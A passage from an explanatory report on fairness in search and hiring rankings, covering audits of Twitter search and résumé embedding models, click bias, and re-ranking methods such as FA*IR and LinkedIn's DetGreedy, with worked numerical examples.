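For Sanders, more than three quarters of the Democratic lean was already in the input. People tweeting about the Republican candidates leaned slightly Democratic on average, but the ranking turned this into a mild Republican lean. The output alone would not show that the shift was larger than the final lean. The last two rows show that wording matters too, since two queries about the same debate drew on different tweets and the ranking shifted their lean in opposite directions.

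Twitter as a whole leaned Democratic, with an average score of 0.25 for randomly chosen users and 0.30 for randomly chosen tweets. The input figure for the Republican candidates was much closer to neutral because each query selects its own part of the population. As in the accountant search, the collection and the query both act before the ranking, but this framework combines their effects in one input figure.

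Popularity could explain much of the ranking bias that Kulshrestha and colleagues measured on Twitter. They re-ordered the same tweets by number of retweets alone, and then by number of favourites alone, and both orders produced much the same bias as Twitter's own. For Jeb Bush, the ranking bias was −0.40 under Twitter's order, −0.46 by retweets and −0.34 by favourites. A loss listed under "ranking" in the accounts may therefore reflect what users chose to pass on, though those choices depended partly on which tweets Twitter had shown them.

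A Democratic lean in the results for Trump did not favour him, because the sampled tweets from Democratic-leaning authors criticised or mocked him. The author's score also had little or no relation to the content of mildly partisan tweets, although about three quarters or more of strongly partisan tweets came from authors with the same leaning.

The method worked because anyone could collect the tweets that matched a query. As Kulshrestha and colleagues acknowledge, many search systems score items directly against the query without first producing a set of matching items, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the input from that of the ranking. Outsiders can then only compare the output of engines that search similar collections. Where such a set exists, as on the accountants' job platform, the company can save it, but an outside auditor will rarely have access.

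### The number of items and their positions

If a group loses exposure at both stages, an engineer has to decide which one to work on. Jaenich, McDonald and Ounis (2024) argue in *Query Exposure Prediction for Groups of Documents in Rankings* that the number of a group's documents in a ranking affects its exposure more than their positions do. They considered lists of 100 results with the usual logarithmic weights. (Their printed formula puts the 1 outside the logarithm, but their worked example fits the weights in this report's first table.) For each possible number of group documents, they plotted how many orderings of the list would give the group each amount of exposure. Most orderings with the same number of group documents give the group nearly the same exposure, and this exposure rises steadily as the number increases.

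In such a list, ten documents in random positions have a total exposure of 2.1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, while twenty documents average 4.2. Luck in the ordering would therefore almost never make up for having half as many documents.

A ranking system does not order its results at random, however, and one that tends to place a group low will keep producing orderings that are rare among all possible orderings. A harder test compares a small group at the top of a list with a group twice as large at the bottom. It can also replace the logarithmic weights with the steeper curve that Diaz and colleagues used, in which half of the searchers who reach a result stop there.

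| Attention curve and list length | Exposure of 20% of the items, at the top | Exposure of 20%, at the bottom | Exposure of 40%, at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 100 results | 34% | 15% | 30% |
| Logarithmic, 10 results | 36% | 13% | 27% |
| Half stop at each result, 10 results | 75% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Even under Jaenich and colleagues' own assumptions, where a group's documents rank can affect its exposure more than how many there are. In their list of 100, moving one document from last place to first adds 0.85 to a group's exposure, while adding five documents in the last five places adds 0.75. The length of the list matters surprisingly little under the logarithmic curve, but the steepness of the curve matters a great deal. Under the steeper curve, extra documents add hardly any exposure unless they reach the first few places.

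Jaenich and colleagues write that exposure changes substantially only when a group gains a relatively large number of documents, such as five, and that low-ranked documents add little. In the accountant search, retrieving three more women would add nothing to women's exposure on the first page if all three landed on the second. Retrieval still limits what any ordering can achieve, and even randomising the order can leave exposure unequal when the candidate set is unbalanced.

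Because of this ceiling, Jaenich and colleagues built a predictor that estimates each group's exposure before retrieval runs, so that engineers can intervene early. For each query word, the predictor gives each of a group's documents a weight based on how often the word occurs in the document and how rare it is in the group. It then averages the 100 highest weights to keep a single strong document from inflating the estimate, since one document can occupy only one place in the ranking. The predictor combines these averages into a score for the group, giving more influence to words that are distinctive in the whole collection, and scales the groups' scores into predicted shares of exposure.

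They tested it on 96 queries from the 2021 and 2022 TREC Fair Ranking Tracks, measuring the distance between predicted and actual exposure, where 0 is a perfect prediction. For geographic groups retrieved by keyword matching (BM25), the distance was 0.245, about 40% less than the next best method's 0.413. For groups defined by an article's popularity, the predictor was only slightly better, at 0.157 against 0.162. Jaenich and colleagues suggest 0.2 as an example of a maximum distance for deployment. Their predictor stays below that for three of five groupings with BM25 but for none with the learned retrieval method SPLADE, so it works best as a warning about which queries to inspect.

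### Testing résumé retrieval by changing one detail

An experiment can show which details of a text affect a model's ranking, which counting a group at each stage cannot. Economists have long studied discrimination by sending employers fictitious applications that are identical except for, say, the applicant's name. Researchers now test retrieval models in the same way. Most of these models turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and rank résumés by how close their embeddings are to that of the job advertisement.

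*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) audited a two-stage hiring system. An embedding model picked the best résumés for a job, and a language model then summarised them for the recruiter. The researchers used 154 job advertisements and 1,700 résumés, 525 of them synthetic, and gave the résumés different first names typical of Black and white men and women. With five places available, an average of 46% of the top résumés dropped out when only the name changed. Even with 100 places, each of the four embedding models dropped more than 12%.

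Swapping a name for another typical of the same group had nearly the same effect. Replacing line breaks with spaces, which changes nothing about the applicant, made one model, mistral-embed, drop 73% of its top five. Much of the instability is therefore brittleness, meaning that small changes of any kind move the results, so it is weaker evidence of discrimination than it first appears.

The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias. Changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of the résumés in mistral-embed's top five, while the reverse change removed 28%. The other three models showed the opposite gender pattern. When Seshadri and colleagues pooled all versions of the résumés, mistral-embed most often favoured white men and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 most often favoured white women. Because the models differ, each platform would have to test its own.

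Seshadri and colleagues conclude that bias in the system comes mainly from retrieval. The summaries they tested differed meaningfully by race in up to 20% of statistical tests, and by gender in at most 3%. The comparison between stages is loose, because the retrieval figure counts dropped résumés, while the summary figures count tests that found a difference. Their finding that retrieval is very unstable does not depend on this comparison. Instability at retrieval also harms applicants more, since the system never summarises a résumé that retrieval has dropped.

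Pronouns, job titles and other gendered words can reveal a person's gender, as names can. For *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) generated 4,019 freelancer profiles modelled on the French platform Malt, and made twins for 669 of them that differed only in such words. They ranked each twin against the same competitors with 11 embedding models. The table shows results for four of these models when the query was a full project description. Stability is the proportion of cases in which both twins reached the top ten, out of those in which at least one did.

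| Embedding model | Ranking accuracy (nDCG) | Stability, French | Stability, Spanish | Stability, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Embed v2 (large) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| E5 (base) | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

In English and Dutch, all 11 models scored a perfect 1.00. This is compatible with the findings of Seshadri and colleagues, because the English twins differed by only a few pronouns and carried no names. French, Spanish and German mark gender in many more words. In French, nearly every shift that E5 (base) produced favoured the masculine version. The most accurate model, Arctic Embed v2, showed little preference for either gender, yet in Spanish almost half of the profiles that reached its top ten in one version missed it in the other. A platform that tested its retrieval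 only in English would have missed these effects in French and Spanish.

Jouanneau and colleagues warn that a good result does not prove that a model is fair. Their twins leave out names, career gaps and other indirect signals. A model could ignore gendered words and still pass fewer women to the next stage because their profiles describe shorter careers. Such an experiment can therefore show that a model reacts to gender, but it cannot measure how many of the 15 points lost in the accountant search come from that reaction.

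Language models add stages that need testing. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) examines a system in which a language model first rewrites every résumé as a short English text with fixed fields, and an embedding model then compares that text with the job. If an applicant's rank changes, either step could be the cause. Other systems have a language model score the résumés directly. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model scored an underqualified résumé lower with a name, whether male or female, than without one. Another model scored a well-qualified résumé higher with a name than without one. An audit that compared only men with women would have missed both effects.

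### Scores learned from people

Platforms also learn what a good match looks like from employers' reviews, assessors' labels and clicks. A model trained on reviews will reproduce the reviewers' prejudices. Labels depend on the assessors' instructions and outlook, and platforms can afford them for only a small part of a collection. Jouanneau and colleagues avoided this cost by having Google's Gemini label all 1.6 million profile-query pairs. Three members of the team also labelled 80 pairs, and Gemini's labels matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched each other's. This agreement cannot rule out a bias shared by the model and the people.

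Clicks are plentiful and easy to collect, but position bias distorts them. Suppose again that two equally good accountants are at ranks 1 and 10, and that half of the recruiters who look at either profile click on it. Over 1,000 searches, the first gets 500 clicks and the second about 145. The standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, divides each count by the chance that a recruiter looked at the profile (1.00 for the first and 0.29 for the second), which gives 500 for both.

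Now suppose that the accountant at rank 10 is a woman and that prejudice makes recruiters 20% less likely to click on her. She gets about 116 clicks, which the correction turns into 400. This removes the effect of her position but not the effect of the prejudice. The next model will therefore score her below her equally good competitor, and so will later models as long as recruiters behave the same way. People outside the candidate set have no clicks to correct, so a loss at retrieval can also persist from one version of the model to the next.

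These problems matter even more when a fairness rule uses the same scores to decide how much exposure each group is due. In *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) asked whether relevance scores derived from clicks are fit for that purpose. They pointed out that researchers developed the concept of relevance to serve searchers, and that fair-ranking researchers then adopted it as a measure of what people deserve, largely because it was convenient. Clicks reflect value to the searcher, which can differ from what a job seeker deserves or needs. The three researchers set out five conditions that the scores should meet and tested them in simulations on two synthetic datasets and one query from the TREC Wikipedia data.

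| Condition | What it requires | Did the scores meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | More deserving items have higher scores on average | Yes |
| Consistency | Scores settle down with enough training | Yes |
| Stability | Repeated training runs give similar scores | Yes |
| Comparability | Ratios between scores match the true ratios | For groups, but not for single items |
| Availability | Every item has an unbiased score | No |

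The failure on comparability matters for exposure in proportion to relevance, which requires scores that can be treated as amounts. For single items, the correlation between true and inferred relevance was between 0.09 and 0.27 in the three datasets, below the threshold of 0.3 that Balagopalan and colleagues had set. Inferred scores were much more accurate when averaged over groups. In the Wikipedia data, the ratio between the two groups' average relevance was 1.04 with the true scores and 1.02 with the inferred ones. Click-derived scores may therefore be accurate enough to compare men with women as groups, but not to compare individuals.

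Two of the tests are weaker than the conditions they are meant to check. The correlation measures whether the items are in the right order, not whether the ratios between their scores are right. The availability test compares relevance labels that take only a few values with scores that can take any value, so it was almost certain to find a difference, as Balagopalan and colleagues partly concede.

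Using inferred instead of true relevance usually had a small effect on measured fairness. In one synthetic dataset, the disparate treatment ratio, which is 1 when the groups are treated equally, was 3.42 with true relevance and 3.41 with inferred relevance. In the other, it was 2.18 and 2.21. When the groups were unequal in size, the two ratios differed by up to about 0.1 in either direction, and the inferred scores sometimes made a system look fairer than it was.

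This result does little to discredit click-based scores, but the simulation tested them under favorable conditions, because its searchers were unprejudiced and clicked according to relevance and position alone. With prejudiced searchers, the women's average relevance score could fall until their small share of exposure looked deserved, as in the earlier example of the accountants' page. An auditor who has only the platform's scores cannot detect this. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore want engineers to justify relevance as a measure of merit separately for each use, such as hiring or selling goods, and to look for better ways to collect relevance data.

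### When several models make one score

Even the scoring stage can be hard to treat as a single source of a gap, because many scores, like LinkedIn's, combine predictions from several models, often built by separate teams. The combined ranking can be unfair even if each team makes its own model fair. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with an example of four books, which a site ranks by each book's chance of a click multiplied by its expected rating after a click.

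| | Non-white author 1 | Non-white author 2 | White author 1 | White author 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Expected rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Sorting by either component alone puts one non-white and one white author in the top two places, but sorting by the product puts both white authors there. The non-white authors' books are each strong on one component and weak on the other, which gives them a lower product than books that do moderately well on both. An auditor who checked the two models separately would therefore pass both.

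Wang and colleagues prove that fairness does carry over, roughly when each group's scores are symmetrically distributed both before and after the combination. They confirmed this on artificial data by giving the second group the first group's distribution of scores in each component. When the two components were independent, this cut an exposure gap of 0.53 to almost nothing. When the second group's high scores on one component went with low scores on the other, as with the books, a gap of 0.25 remained.

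The same substitution lets engineers simulate repairing one component while leaving the rest unchanged. Wang and colleagues tried this on a large commercial recommender system that combines a prediction of clicks with two predictions of user satisfaction. They took pairs of items from different groups, one clicked and one not, and measured how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. The rate was 59% when the clicked item came from the first group and 74% when it came from the second, a gap of 15.5 percentage points before rounding. In simulation, repairing only the click model reduced the gap to 8.9 points, repairing only the first satisfaction model reduced it to 7.6, and repairing only the second reduced it to 12.5. Repairing all three reduced it to 2.4 points, partly because the second group's rate fell to 65%.

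They then retrained the models with a penalty for unfairness. Retraining any single component left a gap between 0.067 and 0.088, and retraining all three left 0.013. The simulation had correctly predicted that no single repair would be enough. It had also ranked the second satisfaction model as the least useful to repair, but retraining that model closed more of the gap than retraining either of the others. The data had changed slightly between the two experiments, which may explain some of the difference. Neither experiment covers the candidate set, so these figures exclude items that retrieval missed.

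## Re-ranking results to include each group

The smallest change is to keep the relevance scores and re-order the candidate set. Geyik and colleagues built such a step for LinkedIn's recruiter search and chose this approach for practical reasons. Re-ranking works with any scoring model, so engineers can replace the model without redoing the fairness work. It runs after the business rules that remove people from the results, such as those who already work for the recruiter's company, so these rules cannot undo it. It is also easier than cleaning the training data, where other details often reveal a person's gender. Geyik and colleagues still see work on data and models as a useful complement.

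### Re-ranking for variety

According to Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, the most common way to vary search results goes back to a 1998 method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It fills the list from the top and gives each place to the item with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already on the list

The engineer sets λ between 0 and 1, and a lower λ brings more variety. Suppose that λ is 0.7 and that a male tax specialist holds first place. Three people remain: a second male tax specialist with a relevance of 0.88, a male auditor with 0.82 and a female auditor with 0.80. Two people have a similarity of 0.9 if they share a specialism and 0.3 if they don't. The male auditor takes second place because his value is 0.48, compared with 0.47 for the female auditor and 0.35 for the tax specialist. The female auditor now resembles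 someone on the list, so her value drops to 0.29 and she finishes last. Sorting by relevance would also have put her last, so the re-ranking gives the recruiter a more varied page without improving her position.

MMR is an implicit method, which means it diversifies results by similarity alone, without a list of groups. It helps women only if their profiles differ from men's in ways the similarity measure captures. Explicit diversification starts from a list of what the page should cover, which might be topics such as tax and auditing or groups such as men and women.

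One explicit strategy allocates places the way some countries allocate parliamentary seats. For each place, it divides every group's reference share by one plus twice the number of places the group already holds, and the group with the largest result gets the place. If the reference shares are 40% for women and 60% for men, a man takes first place because 0.60 is more than 0.40. The men's figure then falls to 0.60 ÷ 3 = 0.20, so a woman comes second. Continuing in this way puts women at ranks 2, 4, 7 and 9 of the accountant page and raises their share of its exposure from 13.7% to 37.3%. Practical versions also take relevance into account when choosing between groups, which can lower women's share of exposure.

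In *University of Glasgow Terrier Team at the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track*, Jaenich, McDonald and Ounis built on a proportional strategy and varied its inputs to see how they affected fairness. An explicit method needs the right list of groups, and Biega and colleagues withheld that list from teams in the track's first two years.

Methods that trade relevance against variety have another weakness. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, point out that if one group's scores are much higher than the other groups' scores, a bonus for variety cannot correct that group's overrepresentation. They propose hard limits instead.

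### Minimums, maximums and the role of chance

Celis and colleagues let whoever uses their method set the minimum and maximum number of items from each group that may appear in the top 1, the top 2 and so on down the list. The system then looks for the most useful ranking within those limits, and the researchers study how hard that search is.

How hard it is to find the best ranking within the limits depends on how many listed attributes an item can have. If every item belongs to exactly one group, a computer can find the best ranking quickly. If an item can have three or more attributes, such as a gender, an ethnicity and an age band, even deciding whether any ranking meets all the limits is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Celis and colleagues offer a fast approximate method for cases where the limits are all maximums, provided there are plenty of suitable items.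 With three attributes per item, it guarantees only a fifth of the best possible value and may allow up to twice each maximum, so a limit of three men could let in six. Celis and colleagues expect it to do better in practice.

Zehlike and colleagues' FA\*IR algorithm uses a statistical test to set the minimum number of places for the protected group. The test compares the ranking with one built by tossing a weighted coin for each place, with a chance p of picking the protected group. A ranking fails if, counting from the top down to any rank, the group has so few places that the coin would produce that number or fewer at most 10% of the time. If women are the protected group and p is 40%, the first five places must include at least one woman and the first nine at least two.

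Testing at every rank gives a fair list many chances to fail by bad luck. The problem is small on a page of ten with p = 40%, where about 11% of coin-toss lists fail at least one test. It grows on longer lists, and Zehlike and colleagues correct for it by making each test more lenient. For 1,000 places and p = 50%, each test needs a threshold of about 1% to keep the overall failure rate at 10%.

The algorithm keeps two queues, one for each group, sorted by score. If the minimum for the next place requires a protected candidate, it takes the highest-scoring one. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring candidate left in either queue. On the accountant page, FA\*IR with p = 40% moves the two women from ranks 7 and 10 to ranks 5 and 9. With p = 25%, it changes nothing, because the test requires only one woman in the first nine places.

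This tolerance is sensible for judging a single list, which may have too few women by chance, but it is less convincing as a rule for making lists. When women have lower scores, FA\*IR includes only the smallest number of them that chance could plausibly produce, and it does so in every search. In one experiment, Zehlike and colleagues ranked 1,000 people by their predicted risk of reoffending, lowest first. African Americans made up 51% of the data but only 25% of the original top 1,000. With p = 50%, FA\*IR raised this to 46%, and nDCG, calculated from the same scores, fell only from 1.00 to 0.99. One person still dropped 319 places, a loss that an average over a long list can hide.

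### LinkedIn's rule, step by step

Geyik and colleagues skip the statistical test and simply round the reference share times k down for the minimum and up for the maximum. Their algorithm DetGreedy fills the list one place at a time:

1. It finds the groups that would fall below their minimum if they did not get this place.
2. If there are any, it takes the highest-scoring next candidate among those groups.
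3. If there are none, it takes the highest-scoring next candidate from the groups that are still below their maximum.

For the accountants, a target of 40% works out as follows.

| Place | Minimum number of women | Women placed so far | DetGreedy picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Man |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Man |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Woman, formerly 7th |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Man |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Woman, formerly 10th |
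| 6 | 2 | 2 | Man |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | Man |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | Woman, from the second page |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | Man |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | Woman, from the second page |

The men who were 8th and 9th move to the second page. With a target of 25%, the same ten people stay on the first page, but the women move up to ranks 4 and 8.

| Method | Women's ranks | Women's share of places | Women's share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
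| Original order | 7, 10 | 20% | 13.7% |
| FA\*IR, 40% | 5, 9 | 20% | 15.1% |
| DetGreedy, 25% | 4, 8 | 20% | 16.4% |
| DetGreedy, 40% | 3, 5, 8, 10 | 40% | 32.8% |
| Dealing out places like seats, 40% | 2, 4, 7, 9 | 40% | 37.3% |

Even when women hold 40% of the places, DetGreedy gives them less than 40% of the exposure. It places each woman at the last rank the rule allows, because there is always an unplaced man with a higher score. A representation constraint of this kind therefore limits the gap in exposure but does not eliminate it.

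The 40% target also becomes impossible to meet further down the list. The fifth woman is at rank 13, and the target requires a sixth by rank 15. The candidate set contains only five women, so the platform can only fill the remaining places with men. The 25% target is met at all 20 ranks.

DetGreedy can fail even when candidates are plentiful, if there are four or more groups. Suppose two large groups have targets of 35% each, two small groups have targets of 15% each, and the small groups have the highest scores. The small groups take the first two places. Both large groups are then due their first member at the third place, but only one can be placed there. Geyik and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with two or three groups. For four or more, they designed DetConstSort, which can rearrange earlier choices, and they prove that it always meets the minimums if there are enough candidates.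 In their simulations, DetGreedy gave the most useful rankings, and LinkedIn adopted it for gender, partly because it was simple to build.

### The test at LinkedIn

In 2018, LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks on a random half of several hundred thousand users of its recruiter search. The other half saw results ranked by score.

| Measure | Order by score | With DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum at every rank | 33% | 95% |
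| Average skew of the worse-off gender, top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent by recruiters | | Within 1%, not significant |
| Messages accepted by candidates | | Within 1%, not significant |

A skew of −0.259 means the worse-off gender held about 77% of its reference share, and −0.011 means about 99%. LinkedIn then extended the rule to all users of the tool worldwide.

The gain in representation is large, but the algorithm is designed to produce it. The message figures are more informative because re-ranking could have lowered them. Recruiters wrote to about as many people as before and received about as many positive replies, so re-ranking did not noticeably make the tool less useful to them. Geyik and colleagues do not split the messages by the candidate's gender, so the test does not show whether women received more messages, let alone more jobs.

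LinkedIn based its target for each search on everyone who met the recruiter's criteria, counted before any model trimmed the list. It applied the rule twice, once before passing the best candidates to a slower model and again after that model had scored them. If the accountants' platform worked like this and all 100 eligible people matched the query, the target would be 40%, and at least eight women would reach the set of 20. LinkedIn's re-ranking therefore began earlier than the common description of it as a change to the last page suggests. But the target still leaves out qualified women whose profiles do not match the recruiter's words.

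It is unclear whether LinkedIn still uses the rule. The company published a broader fairness framework in 2023, and Behzad and colleagues' audit still found women underrepresented on the first page in 2024 and 2025. LinkedIn may have dropped the rule, but rounding could produce a similar pattern. DetGreedy rounds minimums down, so it can leave women almost one place short, a gap of up to 4 percentage points among 25 candidates and less than 1 point among 100. The gap in the audit also faded by about rank 100. A shortfall of several places would be harder to explain under the old rule, unless LinkedIn uses different targets or mislabels many people.

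### When a minimum makes the list better

Employers often assume that a minimum must cost them quality. Whether it does depends on why one group's scores are lower.

Suppose three men have true values to an employer of 10, 8 and 6, and three women have true values of 9, 7 and 5. Prejudice in the training data has divided the women's scores by 1.8, so their scores are 5.0, 3.9 and 2.8. The top three by score are all men, with a total true value of 24. If a rule requires one woman in the top three, the system replaces the lowest-scoring man with the woman who scored 5.0, whose true value is 9. The total rises to 27, the highest possible. If the women's low scores were accurate, the rule would cause the same swap, but that woman's true value would be 5 and the total would fall to 23.

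The scores are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to determine whether the rule adds 3 or subtracts 1. That requires other evidence, such as an experiment that changes only the name on a résumé.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out when the swap improves the selection on average. They model implicit bias, or unconscious prejudice, as dividing one group's scores by a fixed factor. They analyse the Rooney Rule, which America's National Football League adopted in 2002 and which requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head coach's job. They assume that true potential has the same distribution in both groups, with a few people far better than the rest.

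Their formula gives a break-even point for any set of assumptions. Suppose a committee picks two finalists from a large pool, and one person in 100 has ten times the minimum potential. If there are as many women as men, requiring a woman raises the expected quality of the finalists only when bias divides women's scores by more than about 1.85. With two women for every three men, the factor must exceed about 2.25. With fewer than one woman for every four men, the requirement doesn't raise expected quality however strong the bias is, because the best woman in such a small pool is on average weaker than the second-best man. If the rule helps with a given number of finalists, it also helps with one more.

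Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, extend the argument from a fixed requirement of one woman to a minimum at every rank, as in LinkedIn's rule. They prove that some set of minimums always recovers the best ranking under this kind of bias, but finding it may require knowing people's true values. They also show how to do without that knowledge when both groups' true values come from the same distribution. On average, the unbiased ranking then contains each group in proportion to its size at every rank, so a proportional minimum imitates it.

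Celis and colleagues prove that when true values are spread evenly over a range, a proportional minimum recovers nearly all the lost value on long lists, however strong the bias. In the example of six people, requiring women to hold half the places, rounded down, restores the true order of 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5. Such an exact result is unusual, and occurs here because men and women alternate in the true order.

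Real groups rarely have identical distributions. Celis and colleagues tested the idea on the scores of 384,977 people, about a quarter of them women, who took the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. In one simulation with 10,000 places, they assumed that the exam understated women's ability by enough to explain the difference between men's and women's average scores. Selection by exam score alone gave women about 10% of the places. Minimums for women between 11% and 19.4% raised the average ability of those admitted, and 15% raised it most, but a proportional minimum of 25% lowered it. This is probably because women's scores were less spread out than men's, with fewer at the very top, so the two distributions still differed after the averages were corrected.

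The argument also assumes that the pool is unbiased. In the accountant search, suppose biased retrieval let women through only if their marked-down scores were high enough. The five who got through would then tend to be better than the 15 men, and a 25% minimum would be too low even for an employer who cares only about quality. The theorems would better support a 40% target in that case, but too few women would remain after retrieval to meet it.

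A company may also want a minimum for a group because that group has had too few opportunities, and may accept some loss of measured quality to achieve it. Celis and colleagues add that a minimum works only if the employer is sincere, since a prejudiced manager can interview everyone on the list and still hire no women.

### Who gains within a group

A minimum for women does not determine which women benefit. FA\*IR and DetGreedy both keep the order by score within each group, so the women who already ranked highest gain most. With a 40% target, the highest-ranked woman's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.50, while the fifth woman remains on the second page. If the scoring model gives lower scores for career breaks, women who took one stay behind women who did not.

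Rules for several attributes can even reverse the order within a group. Suppose one place is left on a page that still needs a woman and someone over 50. A woman of 35 has a score of 0.80, a man of 55 has 0.78 and a woman of 55 has 0.60. Only the older woman meets both requirements, so the rules put her ahead of the younger woman, who has a much higher score, even though one of the rules is meant to help women.

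Separate minimums can also miss the people who face the most prejudice. A company could meet its minimums for women and for Black candidates by listing white women and Black men, with no Black women. Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022), in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, model this by multiplying the biases. If prejudice halves the scores of women and also halves those of Black candidates, a Black woman keeps a quarter of her true score. They prove that, under general conditions, no choice of separate minimums recovers all the value lost to bias. In one set of cases, the best separate minimums reach only 8/9 of the value of an unbiased selection. Minimums for each combination of attributes, set roughly in proportion to each group's size, recover almost all of the lost value.

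Such combinations also make the best ranking easier to compute, because everyone belongs to exactly one of them. But the groups quickly become small. Under LinkedIn's rounding, a group with a reference share of 8% is not guaranteed a place until rank 13, so it could be missing from a page of ten results.

### Wrong labels

All these methods require knowing which group each person belongs to. Many platforms do not ask users for this information, and in some places the law restricts collecting or using it, so they guess from names or photographs. LinkedIn's test also relied on inferred gender.

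A single wrong label can substantially reduce a group's exposure. Suppose the platform labels the top-ranked accountant as a woman although he is a man. With a 40% target, DetGreedy counts him towards the women's minimum, so women appear only at ranks 5, 8 and 10. Their share of the exposure falls from 32.8% to 21.8%, and the platform will not notice the fall if it measures fairness with the same labels.

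Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested this with DetConstSort and five tools that infer race or gender. They used real lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrians. The gender labels came from the people themselves. For race, three paid workers judged each photograph, so the reference labels reflect the workers' perceptions.

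For the chess players, every combination of tools produced a much less fair ranking than correct labels did, and one made the list less fair than it had been before re-ranking. That combination mistook 15 white men and two Asian men for Hispanic men. The algorithm counted them towards the Hispanic men's share, so real Hispanic men ended up with less representation than in the original list. The tools also labelled some high-scoring men as women, which reduced the boost that real women received. The usefulness of the rankings, measured by nDCG, hardly changed in any of these cases, so an engineer monitoring that metric would not have noticed the problem.

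The results were better for the equestrians on average, but Hispanic men, who were not at a disadvantage in the original ranking, fell behind after re-ranking. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers should not use inferred labels in a fair ranking algorithm unless the labels are extremely accurate.

Olulana, Cachel and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden or Inferred*, reach a milder conclusion. They compared seven strategies, some using DetConstSort and one using a ranking model trained with a penalty for unfairness. As they added errors to the gender labels, re-ranking held up better than the trained model. Using inferred labels also worked better than ignoring gender when at most about 10% of the labels were wrong.

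The two studies probably differ because of group size. Olulana and colleagues worked with two genders, while Ghosh and colleagues combined gender with race, which produced some very small groups. If a group has 20 people among 1,000 and a tool wrongly assigns 2% of everyone else to it, the tool adds about 20 outsiders, so about half the people with the label do not belong to the group. The same error rate would barely affect a group of 400. Inferred labels may therefore be good enough for a rule about men and women, but they are much riskier for the small combined groups that Mehrotra and colleagues' theorem supports using.

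The critical review *Fair ranking* (2022) called uncertain labels an open question for fair ranking algorithms in general. Olulana and colleagues mention newer methods that take the error rates into account. Ghosh and colleagues considered giving the algorithm probabilities instead of fixed labels, but object that the results would then be fair only on average over many rankings. They accept this for online dating but not for hiring, where each search can decide someone's job. Platforms can also ask people directly which group they belong to, but they must then choose the categories, and people who fit none of them cannot benefit. Where people do not want to answer, or someone could misuse the answers, Ghosh and colleagues think designers should seriously consider whether an algorithm should rank people at all.

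## Sharing exposure across many rankings

LinkedIn's rule sets how many women must appear by each rank, but one person still comes first and another tenth. Among Singh and Joachims's six job seekers, the men and women differ by 0.03 in average relevance, but sorting by score makes them differ by 0.32 in average exposure. No fixed order of these six people gives both groups the same average exposure. The closest puts one group at ranks 1, 5 and 6, with an average exposure of 0.58 compared with 0.52 for the other group.

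More accurate scores don't solve this, because they determine who comes first but not how much more attention first place brings. Visser (2022), in *Investigating fair rankers under the expected exposure framework*, tested two systems on the small dataset from the 2020 TREC track. The system that always returned the same order gained most from fairness-aware re-ordering, and improving its accuracy did not help. Better accuracy did help the other system, which already varied its results for fairness. A platform has to vary the order between searches to give near-equals nearly equal exposure.

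### A linear programme for six applicants

Six people can stand in 720 different orders, and the 20 accountants in the candidate set in more than two quintillion. Singh and Joachims avoid searching through them by working with a matrix of probabilities, P, in which the entry Pij is the chance that person i appears at rank j. This takes only 36 numbers for six people and 400 for 20. If vj is the weight of rank j and ui is the relevance of person i, the method solves this problem:

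maximise Σi Σj ui Pij vj

Each row of the matrix must add up to 1, because everyone gets exactly one place, and each column must add up to 1, because every place holds exactly one person. The fairness rule is one more constraint. For equal exposure it is

(1/3) Σ(men) Σj Pij vj = (1/3) Σ(women) Σj Pij vj

Exposure is proportional to relevance when the left side divided by the men's average relevance, 0.79, equals the right side divided by the women's, 0.76. All these expressions are linear in the entries of P, so the problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

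The six-applicant case can be solved by hand. The equal-exposure constraint works like a handicap in sport. Subtracting 0.015 from each man's score and adding it to each woman's gives both groups scores of 0.785, 0.775 and 0.765. The best man and the best woman now tie for the first two places, the second-best pair for the next two, and the third pair for the last two. If each pair shares its places equally, both groups have an average exposure of 0.55.

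| Applicants | Relevance | Places they share | Expected exposure of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best man and best woman | 0.80 and 0.77 | 1 and 2 | 0.82 |
| Second man and second woman | 0.79 and 0.76 | 3 and 4 | 0.47 |
| Third man and third woman | 0.78 and 0.75 | 5 and 6 | 0.37 |

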